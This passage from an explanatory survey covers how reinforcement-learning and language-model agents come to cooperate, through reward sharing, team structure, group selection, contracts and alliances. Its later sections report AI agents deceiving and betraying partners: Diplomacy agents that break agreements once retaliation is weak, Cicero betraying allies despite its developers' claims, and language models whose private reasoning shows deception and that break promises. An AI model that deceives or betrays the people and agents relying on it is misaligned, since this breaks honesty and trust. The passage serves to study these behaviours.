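If the players cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$, raising $p$ changes the first player's own payoff at a rate of $-(1+q)$, as for the independent learners discussed earlier, and the second player's at a rate of $4-q$. The new gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial U_1}{\partial p} = -\left(1-\frac{t}{2}\right)(1+q) + \frac{t}{2}(4-q) = 2.5t - 1 - q.$$

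Full cooperation is stable only if the gradient is positive when the other player always cooperates. Setting $q=1$ gives $2.5t > 2$, or $t > 0.8$. Above this value, it is positive for every $q$, so both players learn to cooperate wherever they start.

Mutual defection stops being stable much earlier, because with $q=0$ the gradient is positive once $t$ exceeds 0.4. When $t$ is between 0.4 and 0.8, each player does best to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates. For example, the payoffs at $t=0.6$ are as follows:

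| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Defect** | 3.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Partial reward sharing has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. Unless the players start with exactly the same probability of cooperating, learning widens the difference until they coordinate on an outcome where one always cooperates and the other always defects. Their joint return is then 5, compared with 2 for mutual defection and 6 for mutual cooperation.

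At the threshold of 0.8, a player keeps 60% of its own payoff and receives 40% of the other's. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own payoffs that players can keep while resolving the dilemma. A lower level means a stronger temptation to defect. With $n$ players, the level is never below $1/n$, the share at which everyone has the same objective.

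This level is difficult to calculate for a game like Harvest, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates it by training selfish agents and then gradually increasing how much reward they exchange until they start to cooperate. The threshold differs from game to game, so it's a coincidence that OpenAI Five's second run also used 0.8. In a team of five, that setting leaves a hero only 36% of its individual rewards.

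### From rivals to partners in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players move paddles to hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two independent Q-learners to play it from screen images. A player that missed the ball always got −1. The researchers varied the other player's reward, $\rho$, from 1, which is ordinary Pong, to −1, which penalises both players whenever either misses.

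| Reward for scoring ($\rho$) | Average hits per point | Average frames before serving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 393 |

When a miss penalized both players equally, they sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth almost indefinitely. The edge also limited the effect of their occasional random moves by blocking movement in one direction. They didn't always find this pattern, so the length of rallies varied greatly.

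Rallies in ordinary Pong lasted several hits because both players were good at defending, not because they were cooperating. At $\rho=-0.5$, both players were penalized whenever a rally ended, yet rallies were short. A shared interest in keeping the ball in play therefore did not make these agents cooperate until their penalties were nearly equal. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that agents with more accurate estimates of future reward might have started cooperating at higher values of $\rho$.

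The Pong experiment shows that agents can learn to coordinate closely without an opposing team. But it doesn't separate the effects of competition and shared incentives, because changing $\rho$ from 1 to −1 removes the players' rivalry and gives them a common goal at the same time. Sharing the ordinary rewards equally would not have separated these effects either, since 1 and −1 average to 0 and the agents would have had nothing to learn from.

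### Teams that are not at war

Teams need not be in direct conflict. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided agents into teams whose members shared all rewards equally, and had them play games in which teams could also benefit from cooperating with each other.

In one experiment, 30 agents played the donation game described earlier, with benefit $b$, cost $c$ and randomly chosen partners. If an agent meets a teammate with probability $\nu$ but doesn't know which team its partner belongs to, the researchers calculate that it should cooperate when

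$$\nu \geq \frac{2c}{b+c}.$$

With $c=1$, this threshold is about 0.67 for $b=2$ and 0.33 for $b=5$. In five teams of six, agents quickly learned to cooperate with teammates in both cases, even though $\nu$ was 0.2, which should have made defection the better choice. They defected against outsiders when $b$ was 2 but cooperated with them too when $b$ was 5.

The formula probably overstates the temptation to defect. It splits the net gain from helping a teammate between two agents, but assigns the full cost of helping an outsider to the agent who helps. In the experiment, all six team members shared both the gain and the cost. Helping a teammate changes each member's reward by $(b-c)/6$, and helping an outsider changes it by $-c/6$, so the threshold is $c/b$. For $b=5$ this is 0.2, which equals the chance of meeting a teammate.

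This correction doesn't fully explain the result, because the agents could see which team their partner belonged to, and helping a known outsider always leaves the agent's team worse off in that round. Radke and colleagues compare the behaviour to reciprocity between human groups, but they did not test what caused it.

They also tested teams in Cleanup, with six agents. Two teams of three and three teams of two both collected more reward than a single team of six, while agents without teams did badly. With a single team, four agents usually cleaned the river and two picked apples. With smaller teams, two of the six usually cleaned and four picked, which kept the river clean enough and left more agents to harvest.

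So some conflict of interest between teams increased the joint return. Guo and colleagues similarly found that partial reward sharing worked better in Cleanup than a common reward. However, the outcome was less fair. With three teams of two, one team typically picked apples while the other two each provided a cleaner.

### Varying sharing and opposition separately

A direct test would train the same agents in the same game with and without reward sharing, and with and without an opposing team. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this, though two come close.

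In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) trained four agents in a survival game similar to Minecraft, where they gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Agents with individual rewards completed more of the game's goals than agents with a shared reward or agents that gained a reward of 1 for attacking each other and lost 0.5 for being attacked. Ye and colleagues suggest that credit assignment was harder with the shared reward. The experiment changed only one factor at a time and had no rival teams, so it can't show whether a shared reward becomes more useful when a team has an opponent.

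The self-interested agents still helped each other without any reward for doing so. More than 90% of the times an agent used a crafting table, another agent had built it.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) isolates reward sharing in a cooking game with no opponents. One agent supplies ingredients and the other cooks. In the best reward scheme, each ingredient the cook places earns the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5. A control version gives the cook all 6. The team's total stays the same, so any difference in what the agents learn should come from how the reward is split. Running both versions with and without a rival team would provide the missing test of what competition adds to reward sharing.

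## Rival groups whose members have their own interests

A team with a rival has more difficulty acting as a group when each member keeps its own rewards. Leibo and colleagues expect the rivalry to make such members more cooperative.

Competition could make a group more coherent through selection, if the behaviour of winning groups spreads, or through incentives, if members personally gain when their group wins. Selection takes many groups and generations, while incentives can affect agents that learn within a single lifetime.

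### Selection between groups

The earlier pool game, in which groups of five triple their contributions and split them equally, shows why selection between groups is possible but difficult. Within a group, agents that don't contribute always end up 1 ahead of those that do. But contributors can do better on average across groups if most of them are grouped together. The table shows what happens when five contributors and five non-contributors form two groups.

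| Contributors in each group | Contributors' average payoff | Non-contributors' average payoff | Variation between groups ($F$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 36% |
| 3 and 2 | 0.56 | 1.44 | 4% |

$F$ is the share of the variation in behaviour that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if every group has the same mix of contributors and non-contributors, and 1 if everyone in a group behaves alike. On average, contributors earn $3F-1$ more than non-contributors, so if agents copy whatever earns more across the whole population, contributing spreads only when $F$ is above one third. In groups of five drawn at random from a large population, $F$ is one fifth, so contributors earn 0.4 less, which is the cost of contributing calculated earlier.

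Competition between groups can help contributors further if groups with more resources replace those with fewer. But groups also tend to become more alike, because members move between them and selfish members do better within each one. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language-model agents, notes that selection based on payoffs relative to a small group favours whoever does better than their neighbours.

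### Rivalry as an incentive

Suppose that each member of a group receives $\delta$ for every unit by which its group contributes more than a rival group, and loses $\delta$ for every unit by which it contributes less. Contributing then changes an agent's payoff by $-0.4+\delta$, so a selfish agent contributes if $\delta$ exceeds 0.4. If everyone in both groups contributes, the groups tie and nobody gains or loses from the contest, but every agent gets 2 from the pool instead of 0.

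Experiments with people suggest that such incentives work. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that competition between groups greatly increased contributions within them, even when the groups changed every round. Average earnings rose too.

The contest raises earnings only because the contributions are useful in themselves. If they served only to beat the rival, two evenly matched groups would each spend 1 per member and gain nothing. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, note that conflict between groups has increased cooperation within them but reduced overall efficiency. In their experiment, just letting people compare their group with an independent one increased both cooperation and efficiency.

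### Why repetition or rivalry may not be enough

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, argue that cooperation often evolves when repeated interaction is combined with competition between groups, but that neither reliably produces it alone. They simulated populations of 40 groups with 24 individuals each, in which successful strategies spread from one generation to the next.

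The individuals play a game in pairs. Each player has 1 unit and can transfer any part of it to the other, who receives double the amount sent. The second player sees the first player's transfer before choosing its own. If a player gives $x$ and its partner gives $y$, the player ends up with $1-x+2y$. Each player therefore gets 2 if both give everything and 1 if both give nothing.

A strategy consists of a first transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's latest transfer. Escalating strategies give more than the partner gave, when possible, and de-escalating strategies give less. Ambiguous strategies give more than a stingy partner but less than a generous one.

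The researchers compared three scenarios. In the first, individuals play repeatedly with a member of their own group, and groups don't compete. In the second, individuals play once with a groupmate and once with an outsider, using a separate strategy for each. Groups sometimes compete, and the winning group replaces the losing one. The third scenario is the same as the second, except that groupmates play repeatedly. Across all three, the researchers tried 936 combinations of assumptions and simulated 50 populations for each.

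With repetition alone, escalating strategies often spread at first but never lasted once ambiguous strategies were possible. A simplified calculation shows where the weakness lies. Suppose an escalating player responds to a transfer of $y$ by giving $1-s(1-y)$, so that $s$ measures how strongly it reacts when its partner holds back. In a long interaction, a partner that always gives $y$ earns

$$1-y+2\left[1-s(1-y)\right] = 2+(1-2s)(1-y)$$

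per round. If $s$ is below one half, this is more than the 2 it would earn by giving everything. But when everyone gives everything, $s$ has no effect on anyone's behaviour, so random mutations can gradually lower it. In the simulations, ambiguous strategies then invaded, and de-escalating ones displaced them. Extending the interaction from 100 to 1,000 rounds made little difference.

The cooperative Q-learners discussed earlier could only cooperate or defect. These results suggest that their cooperation might be less stable if they could hold back slightly, although learners explore and adapt differently from an evolving population.

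Group competition alone worked only if three conditions held. Migration had to be limited (8 of the 24 individuals in each group rather than 16), the richer group had to be very likely to win, and migration had to happen before the game rather than after. Individuals that migrate after playing take their gains with them, so a cooperative group may have little left when it faces its rival. Cooperative groups also lose their advantage if they compete against their own descendants.

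Together, the two mechanisms often led to cooperation where neither was enough by itself. Only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies was between groups, which would be far too little to sustain cooperation in the pool game above. But here repetition already makes cooperation advantageous as long as partners respond firmly enough, so rivalry only has to favour groups where this is still true over those where cooperation has started to collapse. Cooperation stayed largely within groups, and individuals usually evolved de-escalating strategies towards outsiders.

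### The experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues then ran a one-shot version of the game with members of two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. The groups lived about 30 km apart and had no memory of hostilities between them. Each player received five kina, about half a high daily wage for informal work. Players knew their partner's group but not their partner's identity.

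First movers gave more to members of their own group, and the odds of a higher transfer were about six times as great as with an outsider. Second movers decided in advance how they would respond to each possible transfer. They tended to escalate with their own group and de-escalate with outsiders, as the model with both mechanisms predicts.

This pattern fits the combined model better than either mechanism alone, but it can't show how people came to behave this way. Favouritism has other possible causes. In a simulation described in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (2019), individuals with arbitrary group tags learned to favour their own group because they treated outsiders as all alike, even though the groups were not in conflict. The detailed pattern of escalation and de-escalation is therefore better evidence for the model than the favouritism is.

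*Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises* (2025) summarises an older argument that altruism within groups and hostility towards outsiders could have evolved only together, by promoting conflict. Efferson's model does not require hostility, since individuals can cooperate with outsiders and groups may compete without violence, for example when one group's culture displaces another's.

### Evolving what agents care about

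In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) brought selection between groups into reinforcement learning. They used Cleanup and Harvest and let social preferences evolve instead of choosing them by hand.

Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its actions, and may also have a reward network, which adds an internal reward based on how well every agent has recently been doing. During play, the policy learns to increase the sum of the ordinary and internal rewards. Over a much longer period, copies of successful networks, with small random changes, replace unsuccessful ones. Only the apples collected and any fines count towards this success, so a reward network can't spread just by giving its agent a large internal reward.

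The researchers varied how they grouped agents and whose return they used to select reward networks. They drew groups of five from a population of 50, either at random or by matching agents that had recently been about equally cooperative. In Cleanup, they measured cooperation by how much an agent had cleaned, and in Harvest by how far its return was below the group's average. Each agent either had its own reward network, selected for that agent's return, or shared one with its group, selected for the group's total return.

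| Reward network | Matching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Joint return of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | By cooperativeness | No improvement |
| One per agent | Random | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate improvement in Harvest |
| One per agent | By cooperativeness | High joint return in both games |
| One per group | Random | Similarly high joint return in both games |

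The pool game helps explain these results. With random matching, an agent whose internal reward makes it clean helps four others that may not clean. They earn more than it does, so its reward network tends to die out. Matching by cooperativeness puts agents that clean together, which increases $F$. If a group shares one reward network, $F$ is 1 for that network because all the variation is between groups, so a network that makes its agents exploit each other lowers its own score.

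Matching without a reward network did not help, presumably because the agents had no evolved preferences for selection to act on. Matching also requires a reliable signal of how cooperative each agent is, which may not be available in other settings. A shared reward network avoids this requirement, but the agents in these experiments still had perfect information about each other's rewards.

The evolved preferences differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to value other agents' rewards. In Harvest, the evolved networks were more complex, perhaps because agents also had to discourage each other from eating too much.

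Wang and colleagues point out that this is not standard multi-level selection, because policies keep switching between reward networks instead of belonging to a lasting group. The groups also never meet or fight over anything, so the experiment shows that selection for group success can produce cooperative motives in selfish learners, but it doesn't test whether facing a rival does. The method resembles reward sharing on a slower timescale, since the researchers chose to select reward networks for their group's total return.

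Selection can work against cooperation when successful individuals are copied across randomly formed groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had language models write selfish or collective strategies for three group games. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user could switch to the model and attitude of a more successful peer. In larger groups, selfish strategies became dominant, and the population earned little.

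One of their games resembles the pool game but doubles contributions instead of tripling them, so contributors lead by $2F-1$ if nobody reacts to what others do. Random groups of $n$ agents have an average $F$ of $1/n$, so contributors are 0.5 behind in groups of four and 0.97 behind in groups of 64, the two sizes the researchers tested in this experiment.

### Tournaments between teams of language models

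In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) adapted Efferson's three scenarios to language models. Six copies of one model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. The prompt used the standard payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), although a table elsewhere in the paper lists different values. The prompt also labelled the moves "action a" and "action b" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" wouldn't influence the agents.

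In the repetition condition, every agent played every other agent. In the group-competition condition, the agents formed two teams of three and played only members of the other team. In the combined condition, they had teams but played everyone. Agents could leave a match early. Every five rounds, the model wrote a plan, criticised it and revised it. The researchers ran five tournaments per condition for each of three models.

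The table shows how often agents cooperated, with 95% confidence intervals for all rounds. First rounds are measured separately because the researchers hid the opponent's identity and team in those rounds.

| Model and measure | Repetition | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all rounds | 0.22 (0.20–0.23) | 0.23 (0.20–0.25) | 0.32 (0.29–0.34) |
| Phi4, all rounds | 0.21 (0.18–0.24) | 0.13 (0.11–0.16) | 0.43 (0.40–0.46) |
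| Cogito, all rounds | 0.50 (0.48–0.53) | 0.59 (0.56–0.62) | 0.55 (0.52–0.57) |
| Qwen3, first rounds | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Phi4, first rounds | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Cogito, first rounds | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined condition, while Cogito cooperated most under group competition alone. Cogito also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so Tonini and Galke suggest that its behaviour was less strategic. The intervals are probably too narrow, because moves within a tournament influence each other and there were only five tournaments per condition.

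### Was it the rivalry?

The prompt gave the agents a different goal in each condition: the highest personal score under repetition, the highest group score under group competition, and both in the combined condition. A group's score was the sum of its members' points.

This change alone could explain why teammates cooperated. An instruction to seek a high group score works like reward sharing, which makes cooperating with a teammate the better choice even without a rival team.

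Agents in the group-competition condition never played against a teammate, so their low cooperation rate does not measure cooperation within groups. They also played repeated matches, whereas Efferson's version of this scenario has single encounters with both groupmates and outsiders. The tournament therefore has no condition that isolates the effect of group competition on teammates.

In the combined condition, six of the 15 matches were between teammates. If Phi4 agents had treated outsiders as they did under group competition alone, and all matches had been equally long, they would have had to cooperate with teammates about 88% of the time to reach the overall rate of 43%. Adding matches between teammates could therefore account for the entire rise. Tonini and Galke report that most of the extra cooperation was within teams, with the largest gap for Phi4.

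The first-round results may seem to avoid this problem, since agents couldn't tell whether they faced a teammate. But two of an agent's five opponents in the combined condition were teammates. If an unknown opponent cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating changes the group's expected score in that round by

$$0.4(3-2q)-0.6(1+q)=0.6-1.4q.$$

This is positive if $q$ is below about 0.43, so an agent trying to increase its group's score may have good reason to cooperate with a stranger. Concern about the other team's score would weaken this reason. The first round also began a longer match, so agents could cooperate in the hope that their opponent would reciprocate later.

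Finally, the experiment involved no training. The agents revised their plans, but the models stayed the same, so the results show how existing models respond to a situation, not what they would learn from competition. Changing the prompt and the opponents can make some models cooperate considerably more, especially with teammates. This finding is much weaker than the paper's claim that competition between groups is essential for maintaining cooperation. *The Energy Society* (2026) repeats that claim, but also cites evidence that competitive pressure to survive made language models worse at a debate task.

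### Labels, norms and favouritism

No direct replication of the tournament seems to exist, but later work has separated some of the factors it combined. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, placed eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Chen then tested the agents with and without this history, and with and without visible group labels.

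When agents couldn't keep any points for themselves, a label was often enough to produce strong favouritism. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a clear effect, the median gap between points given to the agent's own group and to outsiders was about 6, but it fell to about 2 when agents could keep points. History then mattered more, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models.

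Chen also wrote artificial histories to find out what the agents were responding to. Favouritism nearly disappeared when the histories showed group members treating everyone equally, and it reversed when they showed members favouring outsiders. This suggests that the agents were copying their group's behaviour. The agents were not competing, so a language model can favour its own group without rivalry. Group labels alone seem unlikely to explain much of the cooperation in Tonini and Galke's tournament, where a move could reduce an agent's payoff.

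Stronger models don't necessarily show more favouritism. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real interactions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did much the same. However, Astra showed strong favouritism after reading an artificial history in which each group favoured its own members.

Labels can also divide a population that would otherwise cooperate. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied agents built on different model families and varied which family labels the agents could see. By giving some agents false labels, the researchers traced the loss of cooperation to the labels rather than real differences between the models.

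### Group conflict in reinforcement learning

Several studies have trained or simulated groups whose members keep some interests of their own, but none directly tests rivalry between groups. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) rewarded each agent with a weighted mixture of its own reward, its team's average and the whole population's average. In the best cases, agents with some personal or team interest earned over 30% more than agents rewarded only with the population's average.

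For the donation game with benefit $b$ and cost $c$, Radke and colleagues calculate that an agent should cooperate when

$$\phi\left(\nu-\frac{2c}{b+c}\right)+\omega\,\frac{b-c}{2} \geq \psi c.$$

Here $\psi$, $\phi$ and $\omega$ are the weights on the agent's own reward, its team's and the population's, and $\nu$ is the chance of meeting a teammate. With $b=5$, $c=1$, $\nu=0.5$ and no weight on the population, defecting becomes better once an agent's weight on its own reward exceeds one seventh. The formula makes the same assumptions as the earlier one for teams, so it may overstate the temptation to defect. In several settings, agents learned to cooperate even where defection was the better choice under the formula. These experiments show that teams can tolerate some self-interest, but they don't show how a rival would affect that tolerance, because no team gains from another's loss.

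*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) creates a form of selection between groups by letting a subpopulation grow when its returns improve. It was designed to help agents find better policies and complementary roles, so it too does not settle how rivalry affects selfish members. In *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022), two hostile groups meet, and agents redirect their antisocial behaviour from their own group to outsiders. However, agents receive a smaller built-in penalty for harming outsiders, which already gives them a reason to target outsiders instead. Even then, the groups coexist peacefully most of the time.

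A more direct test could use two groups playing Cleanup side by side, with each agent keeping its own apples and the more productive group earning a bonus. Researchers could vary the bonus to find out how strong the rivalry must be before selfish agents start cleaning. They could then remove the rival and continue training. Agents that had learned to value the group's success would keep cleaning, while those that had cleaned only to win the bonus would have reason to stop.

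## Alliances among three or more rivals

In the experiments on rival groups, the researchers assigned each agent to a group. When three or more agents each compete for themselves, they can choose their own allies. Two of them may do better by teaming up against a third, even though each would prefer to win alone.

### A social dilemma inside a zero-sum game

Two players in a zero-sum game have nothing to gain by cooperating, but when there are three, two can cooperate to gain at the third's expense. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study this in a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player gives one of its starting chips to another player or discards it. Once all the starting chips are gone, the player who has received the most chips gets a payoff of 1, and players who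 tie for first place share it.

Suppose each player has only one chip, all three choose at the same time, and the third player always discards. The table shows the payoffs to the other two.

| | Other gives | Other discards |
|---|---|---|
| **Give** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| **Discard** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The three players' payoffs sum to 1, so subtracting one third from each would make the game zero-sum. If the two players exchange chips, they split the 1 equally and the third player gets nothing. But a player who receives a chip and discards its own gets the full 1. If the other player gives with probability $q$, giving yields $q/2$ on average and discarding yields $q + (1-q)/3$, which is $1/3 + q/6$ more. The two players therefore face a prisoner's dilemma.

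Hughes and colleagues define an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma that two players face when the others keep their policies fixed. They generated 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two actions, and 54% contained an alliance dilemma.

Some alliances need less trust. *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (2026), a theoretical study of players who divide limited budgets among several contests, shows that a player can sometimes raise both its own payoff and an ally's by giving the ally part of its budget.

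### Independent learners and contracts

When Hughes and colleagues trained three independent learners to play Gifting, the agents soon stopped giving and ended in a three-way draw. The researchers then replaced one learner with a program that copied the moves of one of the other two. The copied learner began to give, and it shared the win with the program. So the agents could learn to cooperate with a reliable partner, but they didn't become reliable partners when all three were learning.

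An opponent that always plays the same action can beat two learning agents that fail to coordinate. In the game Odd One Out, three players each pick one of two actions, and a player wins if its choice differs from both of the others. Suppose one player always picks A. The other two could take turns picking B and each win half the time. But for each of them, picking B is better when the other picks A and makes no difference otherwise. Both therefore learn to pick B, and the player that always picks A wins every round.

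These results suggest that a common rival is not enough to unite selfish learners. Every pair in Gifting had a rival and could gain by allying against it, but no alliance formed.

At each step, an agent could propose a contract that named a partner and a move for each of them. If two agents proposed the same contract, the game forced both to carry it out. Two agents that could make contracts consistently shut out a third that couldn't. When all three could, they competed for deals, and those that signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

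The researchers also tried contracts that agents could break, with a penalty of 1 for failing to deliver within six steps. Early in training, agents act almost at random and break most of their contracts, so they learn not to sign any. To prevent this, the researchers made each agent propose a randomly chosen contract at least half the time during training. The agents first signed contracts to discard their chips and later learned to exchange them, although they gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts.

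A single player controlling two of the seats would exchange chips even without contracts, so the allies are better described as separate agents with a dependable way to trade than as one agent with a shared goal. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) extends the use of contracts to language-model agents, which negotiate their own before play. A program enforces some of these contracts, and a judge interprets others written in ordinary language.

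### Training with hidden loyalties

Contracts require someone to enforce them. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, instead changed the rewards that agents receive during training. In each episode, the method divides the agents into random groups and gives each agent random weights on the rewards of its group's members, including itself. Agent $i$ then receives

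$$r_i' = \sum_j T_{ij}\, r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is agent $j$'s original reward and the weights $T_{ij}$ add up to 1. For example, an agent that draws 0.9 for itself and 0.3 for its only teammate receives 75% of its own reward and 25% of the teammate's.

Agents see only noisy versions of these weights, and some see them more accurately than others. An agent that doesn't know whether its partner is a teammate can learn something from the partner's behaviour, since teammates have more reason to cooperate. Baker expected this to teach agents to treat others as others treat them. He then tested the agents in the original games, with no reward sharing, and told them so.

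One test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −2. By the condition given earlier, win-stay, lose-shift is not stable with these payoffs at any discount factor below 1. Selfish learners ended up always defecting, while agents trained with random sharing learned to cooperate with each other. Their cooperation was conditional, since they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

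Agents learned to defect when both saw the same noisy weights. Neither could then learn anything about the weights from the other's behaviour, so the result supports Baker's explanation. Reciprocity also never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and knew exactly who their teammates were, which is the setup in most games with fixed teams.

In groups of three, agents learned to judge strangers by watching them, usually cooperating with those they had seen cooperate and defecting against those they had seen defect. They were less reliably loyal to earlier partners. In some runs, agents cooperated up to 60% more with a familiar cooperator than with a known defector, but only if they had often faced older versions of each other during training. Baker adds that later experiments, in which agents could also value harm to others, produced reputations much more reliably.

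### Do these teams resist betrayal?

Baker studied teams using Prisoner's Buddy, a game in which five agents each choose a partner or sit out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gains 1. Selfish learners formed no teams and earned nothing. Agents trained with random sharing formed pairs that often lasted for most of the episode.

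The temptation to abandon a partner, which Baker describes as the game's dilemma, is weak. Suppose Alice and Bob are a pair and Eve chooses Alice. Alice gets 3 whether she stays with Bob or switches to Eve, because either way she gets 2 from the match and 1 from the other agent's unreturned choice. If Eve doesn't choose her, switching leaves her with −1 instead of 2. The lasting pairs are therefore good evidence that agents can learn to find partners and stay with them, but weaker evidence that they resist the temptation to betray them.

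Another game, Oasis, gives agents a stronger reason to betray each other. Three simulated agents need food to survive, but there is only enough for two. They can attack each other, and an agent that dies loses 100 points and stays out of play for 100 steps. Two agents can do well by keeping the third away from the food. But if the third returns at full health while one ally is injured, the other ally may prefer to change sides.

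Among three selfish agents, deaths were spread fairly evenly. Among agents trained with random sharing, up to 90% of the deaths in an episode fell on one agent, which suggests that the other two had formed a coalition. This pattern doesn't show that the two were loyal to each other, because an agent that has just died returns at the edge of the map and may be easier for either of the others to exclude. Agents trained in fixed teams of two and one controlled the food more consistently, so the coalitions that formed on their own were less effective than they could have been.

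Baker did not continue training these agents in the selfish games alone, so their cooperation might be a habit from training that they would lose once betrayal had been rewarded often enough.

### Agreements and betrayal in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate before each round of moves but don't have to keep their promises. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, took agents trained to play without communication and gave them algorithms for making agreements. Two agents could agree not to attack each other for a turn or to make specific moves.

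For agreements on specific moves, the agents looked for deals that benefited both sides. They scored each deal by multiplying the two sides' expected gains over having no deal, and preferred the highest score. A deal that raises each side's chance of winning by 4 percentage points scores 16, while one that raises one side's chance by 7 points and the other's by 1 scores 7. When all agreements were binding, agents that negotiated won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't.

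When agreements were not binding, agents that broke them whenever it seemed useful won two to three times as often as honest ones. The researchers then gave honest agents a way to retaliate. After agent $j$ broke an agreement, a sanctioning agent $i$ chose moves to maximise

$$V_i - \alpha V_j,$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the two agents' estimated chances of winning. With $\alpha=1$, hurting the betrayer counts as much as helping oneself. Frequent betrayers won less often than sanctioning agents when most players were sanctioning agents.

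A more careful betrayer still had a small advantage. It kept its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one was large and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. The researchers tuned the thresholds for both conditions in games against six sanctioning agents. The table shows how the best version behaved.

| | Peace agreements | Agreements on specific moves |
|---|---|---|
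| Win rate compared with a sanctioning agent | 1.7% higher | 1.0% higher |
| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The last row doesn't show how much betrayal helped, because the agent betrayed others only when its position was already favourable. But the timing shows that a long record of honesty is limited evidence of loyalty, because an agent can keep almost every agreement and still break one as soon as retaliation stops being a threat.

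Imposing sanctions also hurts the agents that do it. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one, because agents had some incentive to stop punishing or to start breaking agreements. They did not retrain the agents' policies, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would stay honest if they kept learning.

Cicero, a Diplomacy program that Meta released in 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary language. Its developers described it as largely honest and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey that examined records of its games, found it systematically betrayed allies once they no longer helped it win.

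### Recent experiments with changing alliances

Few recent studies train agents in games where they can choose their own allies. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, used self-play on a four-player game that John Nash and others designed around alliances and betrayal. The agents earned about half of the maximum reward. But the rewards favoured legal moves and short games, and the researchers had removed negotiation, so the score is weak evidence about alliances. Self-play training of language models has also relied heavily on two-player games, according to *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026).

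The most informative recent experiment involves language models that did not train against each other. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players fought over a map of 12 territories. Each secretly aimed to control two particular regions, and the first to succeed won. Players could negotiate in private, send each other troops and break any agreement. The researchers varied how one agent negotiated while keeping its opponents the same.

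| Change to the agent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Told to deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Told to bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Told to seek more support | 30.9% |
| Told to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

Negotiation helped agents, but dealing with only one opponent did not. Agents did better when they could switch partners and get more from a deal than they gave.

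Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, kept 78% of its agreements, compared with about 70% for the agents overall. But its private reasoning indicated deception in 31% of its negotiations, compared with 20% for all agents. This pattern resembles that of the careful betrayer in Diplomacy, although nobody had tuned this agent to behave that way.

Promises may be even less reliable when players have no future round to retaliate in. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine leading language models broke public promises in about 57% of scenarios in one-shot games. This figure includes broken promises that helped other players, so it isn't a rate of selfish betrayal.

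### When the common rival is gone

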